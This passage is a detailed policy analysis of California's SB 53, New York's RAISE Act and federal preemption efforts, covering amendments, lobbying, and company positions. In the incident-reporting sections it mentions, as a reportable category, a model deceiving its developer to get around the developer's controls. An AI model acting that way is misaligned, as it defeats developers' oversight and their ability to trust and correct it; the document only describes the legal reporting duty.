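The best-known cuts came in the first round. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written in the first days of September, reported that the audits had been cut the week before and that the revenue threshold had already risen to $500 million. This means Anthropic endorsed the bill about ten days after the audits were cut.

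The cut in penalties is smaller than it looks. Under the July version, only a developer that knowingly and repeatedly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could face a $10 million penalty. The limit for a first such violation was $1 million, the same as in the final law. Unintended violations that endangered nobody carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid even that by fixing the problem within 30 days. The final version replaced these tiers with a single limit of $1 million and directed courts to consider severity. Repeat offenders gained from this, while developers that made harmless mistakes lost some protection. But for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

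The change to incident reports may matter more. A thief who copies a model's weights can use them months later, or pass them to someone else, and investigators may never connect the harm to the theft. By the time the developer has to report the theft, the state has lost its chance to help contain it.

Cutting both the audits and the protections for contractors weakened the law more than either cut would have alone. Auditors would have seen a developer's internal records. Contractors who test models for dangerous behaviour also see things the public doesn't, and the committee's staff pointed out that the final bill leaves them unprotected. Enforcement now depends mainly on the developer's own reports and on the fairly small group of employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

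### What stayed in

SB 53 kept the safety framework, which must also explain how a large frontier developer uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

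The September amendments introduced a lighter duty for frontier developers with less revenue. These developers must publish a report with each new model giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar basic facts, almost none of which concern safety. But they must also report critical safety incidents, and their employees have the same whistleblower protection as those at larger developers.

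All frontier developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Wiener's office, calls the requirement to report such deception a world first.

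The same press release stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer breaks the rules on frameworks, reports and false statements. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reports that, before the floor amendments, the Department of Justice estimated its share of the work would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, which its existing budget could not cover. The September text moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, so the estimate is now only a rough guide.

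### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association registered as "oppose unless amended" and wrote to Wiener jointly in July and September. The legislature met many of the requests in their first letter, which the July committee analysis quotes at length.

They objected to letting the Attorney General decide who was covered, and that power was removed from the bill. They found the bill's three overlapping definitions of danger confusing, and Wiener folded "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They wanted the bill to leave out harms from publicly available information and harms to which a model did not materially contribute, and the final text excludes both. They asked for an intent standard for false statements and got an exemption for honest mistakes. They also opposed extending the word "employee" to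 contractors, although they would have accepted a separate category that covered both.

Wiener left contractors out altogether, a change Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 and he had refused. The associations were openly asking for it, so it can't be credited to Anthropic, though Anthropic had no reason to oppose it.

The associations' letter can't explain why the audit clause was removed, because they sent it on 12 July, four days before the committee added the clause. The committee's remark about "opposition concerns" shows that Wiener's opponents disliked audits, but not which opponents insisted on removing the clause.

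The associations' main argument, which they were still making in September, was that the law covered developers according to their revenue even though a small company could build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and quoted the Working Group, which had warned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, so this was a shrewd argument to make to him.

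The objection is reasonable, but it seems inconsistent with the associations' other complaints, since dropping the revenue test would put the full duties on more companies. Wiener told the September hearing that he didn't want to give a startup the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI. The light reports for smaller frontier developers were a compromise, but they don't cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations, which was Newsom's original worry.

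The associations had a better case on penalties. They objected that a developer could face a $1 million penalty for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct violations. A court would presumably impose much less for a late form, but the July version had spelled that out and the final one doesn't. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially modified it. Wiener didn't add this, although it matters to any company that releases its models' weights.

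Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed the bill outright. In part of its letter, it objected to the spring version's threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener had replaced on 8 July with one based on the number of computing operations. The Senate Rules Committee still reprinted the objection on 12 September.

By then the other associations had stopped campaigning as if the bill threatened the industry, though they never dropped their formal opposition. Their second letter thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". At the 11 September hearing, the Chamber of Commerce's representative said she would be very brief and referred members to the letter.

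### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom instead of registering a position. In the letter, dated 11 August, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules once they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had pledged to sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models' capabilities relevant to national security.

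Lehane argued that state rules should not duplicate those of "similar democratic regimes". He wrote that federal bodies could run tests that no state could, because some tests need secret information. He warned that Chinese companies would ignore California's law while their American rivals bore its costs. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day with a similar argument about the thousand or so AI bills in state legislatures. It compared their effect to that of California's 1970 environmental review law, which it blamed for making housing much harder to build.

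The point about testing is sound, but SB 53 did not require California to test anything. The EU code binds its signatories to stricter safety commitments, but it would not have been a complete substitute because they don't have to publish their full frameworks. The federal agreement would have been a much weaker substitute because, by OpenAI's own account, it concerned evaluations, while SB 53 also covers published policies, incident reports and whistleblowers.

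Lehane was also asking for more than recognition of equivalent rules, because a developer would have counted as compliant once it signed, whether or not it kept its promises. California could not have penalised a company for breaking its own framework, and if the company had signed a voluntary federal agreement, perhaps nobody could have.

Transformer quoted Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calling the company's stated interest in harmonised rules "very disingenuous" because it had never set out principles for federal regulation. He suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". The letter is better evidence than his suspicion, because it proposed a way around California's rules and suggested no improvements to them.

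The final bill includes an equivalence clause that the July text lacked. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable way to comply, provided the federal rule is at least as strict as SB 53 and is intended to address catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed the clause under incident reporting and thought it might lead to a national reporting standard.

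OpenAI may have prompted the clause, which appeared after Lehane's letter. But the associations had urged Wiener in July to anticipate national and international benchmarks, so the idea may also have come from them. The clause gave OpenAI little of what it had requested. The EU code doesn't count, a voluntary agreement with CAISI isn't obviously a law, regulation or guidance document, and the state decides whether a federal rule is strict enough.

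Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's summary for the news site CalMatters, lists OpenAI among the opponents, but the official records don't. The Senate's list of opponents, which staff verified on 9 September, contains only associations, and the Assembly's list two days later doesn't include OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent. Lehane's letter doesn't mention SB 53. Johnson's headline also implies that the bill requires tests, but the bill only requires developers to explain and report the assessments they choose to make.

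OpenAI therefore withheld its support and sought an exemption that would have removed most of the law's effect on it, but it did not register opposition. This was a softer position than its open opposition to SB 1047. In 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53.

### The silence of Google and Meta

Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on neither list. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the privacy committee's Republican vice chair, asked Wiener, "Why aren't the large platforms taking a position on this legislation?", according to CalMatters. He answered that he couldn't speak for them, and repeated this when she pointed out that he had met them.

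The associations could speak for them to some extent, since Google and Meta, for instance, belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. But an association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wants. In July, two months before Anthropic endorsed the bill, the associations had admitted that the industry was divided. Their letter had a heading on "competing viewpoints in industry", under which they warned legislators not to give some companies an advantage over others.

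Companies also lobbied in private. Transformer heard that most complaints went directly to Wiener's office and concerned paperwork, trade secrets and the patchwork of state laws. Meta stayed silent on SB 53, but it launched a California super PAC in August, which showed that it was still interested in state regulation.

The most likely reason for the silence is that the bill no longer required much. The large developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety policies, and most did, if unevenly. A company that fought SB 53 in public would have had to explain why it objected to keeping its voluntary promises. In 2024 Meta could object that SB 1047 might make it responsible for what strangers did with Llama. SB 53 had no similar provision to object to, especially after the cuts.

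### What Anthropic endorsed

Anthropic (2025) gave two main reasons for supporting the bill. It would legally require practices that Anthropic and other developers already followed. It would also stop competition from tempting developers of more powerful models to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic still preferred federal rules but argued that AI would advance before Congress acted.

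Anthropic now criticised SB 1047 more harshly than it had at the time, writing of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" the earlier bill. The new wording made SB 53 look better and flattered Newsom by implicitly defending his veto of SB 1047.

SB 53 also suited Anthropic better. It gave developers 15 days to report incidents, as the company had requested in 2024, and let them decide what their frameworks contained. It omitted the liability for poor frameworks that Anthropic had also proposed that year, but a developer is unlikely to object to having less liability itself.

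This only partly fits the "Bootleggers and Baptists" explanation, because the law would have cost Anthropic's main rivals very little. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, and the $500 million threshold exempted nearly everyone else. Anthropic more plausibly wanted to stop those competitors from abandoning the practices later, and to earn credit for supporting a law that others had tried to avoid. The safety groups that sponsored the bill shared the first aim.

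Anthropic also listed three improvements it wanted in future. It warned that the 10^26 threshold might miss some powerful models, asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The last two are close to provisions the legislature had just removed from the July text, which required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail" and allowed the Attorney General to redefine who was covered.

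Anthropic's requests support its claim to want stronger rules in some respects, since a company that wanted only the weakest possible law would have had no reason to make them. But it made them after the text was final, when asking carried no risk, and it didn't mention the audits, the penalties or the contractors. The audits would have given outsiders access to Anthropic's internal records too, so its list leaves open how much outside scrutiny it would accept.

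### What the endorsement could have changed

The text did not change after 5 September, so the endorsement cannot have shaped it. The governor's office is much more likely to have done so. Wiener told the September hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode testified that the final round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the administration and others, and Encode told Johnson the same. A sponsor had an obvious reason to suggest that Newsom was already committed while he was still deciding. But Wiener would have been foolish to tell the legislature he had worked with the administration if he hadn't, and he had good reason to consult Newsom, who had vetoed his 2024 bill.

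Anthropic may have influenced those negotiations in private. It could have been one of the "stakeholders", and could have offered its support in exchange for changes, but the public documents don't show such a bargain. The later amendments overrode the change most closely tied to the company, the $100 million threshold.

Anthropic's endorsement probably made little difference to whether the bill passed, because the margins were wide. The Appropriations Committee had passed it 11 to 1 before Anthropic endorsed it, and the privacy committee passed it 12 to 1 afterwards. The Assembly approved it 59 to 7 on 12 September, with 41 votes needed. The Senate's analysis from that night gives the Assembly vote as 45 to 7, but the roll call was not yet available. The Senate agreed to the amendments 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan, with 21 votes needed.

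SB 53, a much weaker bill than SB 1047, won 11 more votes in the Assembly and one fewer in the Senate. It passed both chambers with more than the two thirds needed to override a veto, though the legislature almost never overrides one. Anthropic's endorsement may have made it easier for some Assembly members to vote for the bill, but softer duties and quieter opposition explain the Assembly gain at least as well.

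The remaining uncertainty was whether Newsom would sign. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a prominent critic of the earlier bill, SB 1047, told Transformer shortly before the endorsement that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign by the end of September. That is one person's guess, but it suggests that Anthropic's endorsement could at most have removed the last of the doubt. Newsom had also commissioned the report behind the bill, and his staff had helped to write the bill's final version.

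Newsom still had reasons to hesitate. Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, told the Sacramento Bee that the governor needed the technology industry's money. Transformer wrote that investors close to Newsom might persuade him that SB 53 was too similar to the bill he had rejected.

Against that pressure, the endorsement helped counter the claim that the industry was united against the bill. Trade associations could still argue that the bill was badly drafted, but they could hardly argue that no developer could accept it. The committee's papers show the effect. In July, its staff made the case for the bill by quoting the Secure AI Project. In September, they quoted only Anthropic, so legislators who read the arguments in favour heard them from a company that the law would bind.

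Wiener's office seems to have relied less on Anthropic's endorsement. The press release it issued while Newsom was deciding quotes academics, startup founders, a foundation and Common Sense Media, but nobody from Anthropic. The office may have promoted the endorsement elsewhere, or judged that praise from founders would do more to calm fears about the bill's effect on startups.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite Amodei's lukewarm letter about it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed that bill, and Newsom's office had not helped draft it. Anthropic's support was firmer in 2025, but the other companies' positions and Newsom's involvement had also changed, and those changes probably mattered more. The endorsement may have made it slightly easier for Newsom to sign SB 53, whose terms he had already helped to set.

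Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar, one of the Working Group's three leaders, would join it as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment doesn't show that he favoured the company in 2025. The group recommended outside assessment, which the legislature dropped, and warned against thresholds like the one Anthropic had proposed. But critics who suspect regulatory capture will reasonably ask about his move to a company that supported California's rules, which drew on his group's recommendations.

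### Frameworks that developers can rewrite

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, but lets the developer change the framework at any time. The developer must review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may not learn of the change for several weeks. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one, and no official has to approve it.

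The July version had the same weakness, so the September cuts didn't cause it. The audits would not have fixed it, because auditors would have checked whether a developer's protocol was clear and whether the developer followed it, but not whether the protocol was any good.

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, five months after Newsom signed SB 53. In endorsing the bill, the company had cited the policy as an example of the practices that would become legally binding. The law required Anthropic to follow the current version of its policy but let the company decide what the policy contained.

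Amodei had warned Newsom of this danger in 2024. Publication lets critics compare the two versions, read the company's justification and ask whether it is honest. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk could also bring a penalty. But a developer that openly lowers its standards and then meets the lower ones has complied with SB 53. None of the three improvements Anthropic asked for in September 2025 would clearly have prevented this.

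## New York's RAISE Act: passed in June 2025, rewritten before signature

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. The Senate vote was near-unanimous, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. California's SB 53 had no rules on safety frameworks until Senator Wiener added them in July. SB 53 was law by the time Governor Kathy Hochul dealt with the RAISE Act in December, and she asked the legislature to replace the whole New York bill with California's text. The sponsors won back some of what she had struck out.

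### What the legislature passed

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. When Bores introduced it, he wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The legislature dropped the outside review and the protection for employees before the June vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

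Bores said New York's labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause did. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, he consulted large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill, and removed the audits because the industry refused to accept them. He did not say which companies refused, but his account is clearer evidence of industry influence than California's records, which show only that SB 53 lost its audits to address unnamed opponents' concerns.

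The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed, applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

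Before deploying such a model, the developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The Attorney General could ask for a version with almost no redactions. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The bill passed in June gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. Theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction.

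The strictest clause barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban did not depend on the developer's own assessment of the risk, so the Attorney General could have argued in court that a developer had judged wrongly. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* described the ban more narrowly, as covering models that the developer itself judged too dangerous. "Deploy" also included the developer's own use of a model for anything except training, testing or legal compliance, so a company could not avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban.

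### How a New York governor rewrites a bill

A New York governor can negotiate over a bill after it has passed, whereas Newsom had to sign or veto the text that California's legislature sent him. By long custom, New York's legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be as late as December. If the legislature is in session, the governor then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it.

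During that time the governor can send the sponsors a marked-up text, known as a redline. If the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill, and in the new year the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the agreed changes. MultiState points out that no law requires the legislature to pass the amendment, but that it has never broken such an agreement. Hochul had used the procedure more than any of her predecessors, on about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

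The procedure gives the governor leverage, because sponsors who reject the proposed changes risk a veto. Hochul had shown that she would use it. In 2023 she waited until 22 December to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, which the legislature had passed in June, and then vetoed it.

Rewriting a bill after it passes also hides the bargaining. Newsom's staff had worked on SB 53 before the final votes, so legislators at least debated the result in public. Hochul's changes came after New York's legislators had voted, and much of what is known about them comes from leaks.

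### Six months of lobbying

Opponents used the delay to campaign against the bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, published by the news site Transformer, that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that the network sent New Yorkers text messages urging them to oppose the bill. Gounardes's office referred to "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), but that is a sponsor's own estimate.

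Both sides also raised money for Hochul's campaign. On the industry side, Dayen reported recent fundraisers hosted by Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months and was backing the super PAC Leading the Future, and by Tech:NYC, an association of the city's technology companies. On the other side, Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000, according to Lapowsky. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no impact on government decisions. Dayen's sources suspected that she had let the bill wait so she could collect from both camps, but this is unconfirmed. Because both sides raised money for her, her decision is hard to explain by donations alone.

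In June, opponents could only oppose the bill or propose edits, but after Newsom signed SB 53 in September, they could urge Hochul to copy a law that the largest developers already had to obey. AI companies and startups were pressing for this by December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and a Tech:NYC representative had told the New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law.

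### The redline of 9 December

On Tuesday 9 December, Hochul sent a redline that replaced the entire RAISE Act with SB 53's language, nearly word for word. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) broadly confirmed this after its reporter saw the document.

The redline adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, 15-day reporting deadline and $1 million limit on penalties. It had no ban on releasing dangerous models. Lapowsky reported that the redline went further than Tech:NYC had in its own talks with lawmakers, where the association preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

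The people who leaked the redline were angry and overstated some of their complaints. They told Lapowsky that the RAISE Act had been meant to build on SB 53, but it passed four weeks before SB 53 included a requirement to publish safety frameworks, so it could not have been written to improve on that requirement.

Another source, who had the Chinese developer DeepSeek in mind, complained that Hochul had "just let China off the hook" by deleting the clause on knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The clause treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company whose only such model was a cheap distilled one would have been exempt anyway.

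They were right about the release ban. One source saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill, because the large developers already had to follow the same rules in California. The redline would have let New York's Attorney General punish violations, but it added almost nothing to California's rules.

### Ten days to a deal

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after the redline, so the order can't have prompted Hochul's proposal. He had announced it that week, though, and she knew that the federal government might attack whatever she signed. Her ten-day deadline of 20 December didn't depend on the order.

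The order probably made a veto less attractive to Hochul, a Democrat, because blocking the bill would have seemed to help Trump. When she signed it, she drew a contrast with the federal government, writing on X that it "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

Governor Hochul faced other pressure that week. Leading the Future had begun advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. On 12 December, a group of parents asked her to sign the bill as passed, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media.

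The talks stalled at first. City & State New York reported that Hochul treated the redline as her best offer and that legislators could not accept so weak a bill. Legislators then accepted California's text as the base, and Hochul agreed to strengthen it in several places. She signed the original bill on Friday 19 December, a day before her deadline.

Hochul's approval memo said that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism has some merit, because the bill never defined an "unreasonable risk" or said which safeguards were "appropriate", and a developer facing a $10 million penalty would want to know. That was a reason to define the terms, but Hochul's redline removed the ban altogether.

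The amending bill appeared on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, as PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* records, and the Assembly followed on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The amendment came about a week after the original act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. On paper, the release ban and the $30 million penalties therefore seem to have applied in New York for that week, until the amendment postponed the law to 1 January 2027.

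### The texts side by side

The table compares the bill the legislature passed, which Hochul signed unchanged in December, with SB 53 and the act as amended in March 2026. Hochul's redline matched SB 53 on the revenue threshold, the release ban, the 15-day deadline and the penalty.

| Provision | Passed June 2025, signed December | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in computing costs for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 |
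| Other frontier developers | Not covered | Short reports on new models, and incident reports | As in SB 53 |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
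| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | As in SB 53 |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
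| Extending the reporting rules | Legislature only | Legislature only | The new office may add reporting duties |
| Registration and fees | None | None | Statement every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None |
| Takes effect | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Some law firms' early summaries are unreliable because they mixed up versions of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for example, listed a yearly independent audit, which appears in neither the signed text nor the amendment.

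The new threshold mattered most for developers with large investments but little revenue. City & State New York pointed out that many AI companies attract billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing. Under the June bill, such a company would have had the full duties as soon as it trained a large enough model. Under the amended act, it has only SB 53's lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so it's unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that failed to report.

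It is fair to say that the rewrite gutted the release ban, but California's text was stricter than the June bill in a few other respects. It sets a lower casualty threshold for what counts as a disaster and places at least light requirements on smaller developers. The June bill prohibited only false statements that a developer made knowingly, whereas the amended act, like SB 53, excuses only honest and reasonable mistakes. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

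### What the sponsors kept

The 72-hour reporting deadline was the sponsors' most visible success. California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. Under the amended New York act, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the period can also start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. A developer that operates in both states will have to meet New York's shorter deadline.

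New York thus refused developers the 15 days that Anthropic had requested in 2024 and California had granted.

The shorter deadline applies only to events the law counts as incidents, and the sponsors lost ground on that definition. Developers must report a stolen model only if it has caused death or injury. Lapowsky wrote that the new language required disclosure only after harm had occurred. That is nearly right, but a clause copied from SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them, even if no harm has occurred.

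The sponsors also changed the wording of the rules on safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each risk, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The New York wording may be easier for a court to enforce, because a developer can describe an approach without committing itself to much.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, may matter more than either change. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners and a contact for inquiries. The office can fine it $1,000 for each day without one. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office has no stated power to refuse a complete statement.

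The office can also write rules requiring more reporting or publication, including the transmission of safety frameworks to the state, if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. That could restore parts of the June bill, such as the Attorney General's access to an almost unredacted protocol. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had asked for regulators to be able to update the rules, so New York partly met a request that California had not. But the power covers only information, and the office could hardly use it to bring back the ban on dangerous releases. The amended act also lists only penalties as remedies, leaving out the Attorney General's right to seek an injunction.

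The amended act also left out one of Hochul's own promises. Her memo said that if an outside party had modified a model, the original developer could explain in its report what it did not know. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, saw this as a way for companies to limit their liability. It would have been most useful to developers that give away their models' weights, such as Meta with Llama. The amended act does, however, let a developer correct a report later.

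### Why the opponents could live with it

Andreessen Horowitz's allies softened their tone after Hochul signed the bill. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network said it shared the bill's intent and appreciated her amendments for "Little Tech", its term for startups. It still worried about a growing patchwork of state laws.

Tech:NYC (2025) was warmer, calling the alignment with California "a positive step". This was consistent with its earlier requests, although the final law set a shorter reporting deadline than California's and created an office with open-ended powers to ask for more.

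Leading the Future had the same reasons to accept the signed version. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, had complained that the RAISE Act was part of an uninformed "patchwork" of state rules that would hold the country back and help China, as Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reported. That complaint has much less force against a law that uses California's definitions and threshold. The signed version also dropped the ban on releases, cut the maximum penalty by 90%, and used a revenue test to exempt startups from the main duties. The PAC could accept the text and still campaign against its author, Bores, as a warning to other legislators.

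OpenAI had little reason to fight the signed version, because it already had to comply with nearly the same rules in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a PAC, while it attacked the original bill. He gave as an individual, but New York legislators could reasonably wonder whether he also spoke for the company.

Anthropic had endorsed the California law that Hochul used as the basis for her rewrite, but that is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted New York's June bill. Bores consulted Anthropic, among others, before he dropped the audits. Meta doesn't appear to have taken a public position of its own on the RAISE Act.

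### Pressure, or a common standard

Dayen argues that Hochul gutted the bill for the technology companies that had raised money for her. The redline supports his description of the changes, since it deleted the provisions the industry disliked most and used the text the industry had recommended. His evidence about her motives is weaker. One of Lapowsky's sources thought the super PAC had "scared her", but offered this as a gut reaction. The advertisements began in the same week as the redline, and requests for California's text didn't depend on them.

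Hochul's explanation was that New York and California had created "a unified benchmark" while Washington did nothing, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. This would account for her going further than Tech:NYC wanted, because improving the bill's wording would not have given the two states the same law. It accounts less well for the deal she made, because if uniformity had been her main aim, she would have held out for California's 15 days and flat $1 million penalty. She gave up both within ten days, when the sponsors refused to accept a copy of California's law.

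The better explanation combines the two. Industry pressure set the direction of the changes, and SB 53 let Hochul yield to it and still sign a law. Newsom had no milder text to sign when he vetoed SB 1047, so the whole bill died, whereas Hochul could remove a similar ban on releases and keep the rest. Without SB 53, the RAISE Act might have become law with its ban, but a veto seems likelier, since Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar ban and Hochul had vetoed the non-compete bill.

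SB 53 therefore both helped the RAISE Act pass and limited it. Supporters of the incremental strategy had presented California's law as a floor for other states to build on, but in New York the industry tried to make it a ceiling. Bores claimed afterwards to have proved that California's law was "merely a first step". He is right about reporting and supervision, where New York went further. But neither state requires audits, and New York's sponsors had conceded that point to the companies before Hochul proposed any changes.

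## The attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

While Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress were trying to stop states from passing such laws. They wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Supporters tried to pass it through a budget bill in the spring of 2025 and a defence bill that autumn. Trump then turned to an executive order. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law, and a sponsor of the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand.

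### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that regulated AI would risk losing funds. He had to link it to spending because a budget bill can avoid the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement only if its clauses concern the budget.

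The moratorium included no federal rules for AI developers to replace the state laws. The House version would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act unenforceable before either was enacted.

Cruz had the support of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and of much of the industry. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

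The clause's opponents had little else in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors did the same in late June, mainly to defend their states' right to make their own laws. Parents' groups feared losing state laws on deepfakes and children's online safety. Unions, including the Teamsters, wanted states to keep control over automation at work, and AI safety groups wanted to protect bills like SB 53.

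The safety group Encode AI (2025) said it had led five open letters in six weeks, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents, and called its role "instrumental". The letters show how broad the opposition was, but the clause's fate depended on a few Republican senators, since four could remove it by voting with the Democrats.

Marsha Blackburn mattered most, and her state, Tennessee, had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium that exempted such laws and those on child safety. Critics pointed out that a state law would lose the exemption if it placed an undue burden on AI systems, and Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She then joined Democrats in proposing to delete the moratorium.

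The Senate deleted the clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Cruz himself voted for deletion. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the clause was certain to fail, its remaining supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it against the wishes of child-safety groups and their own governors.

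### Two coalitions compared

Encode, Common Sense Media and several unions opposed the moratorium and also supported SB 53. Encode announced the July amendments to SB 53 eight days after the Senate voted down the moratorium, and cited that defeat as a reason for California to act.

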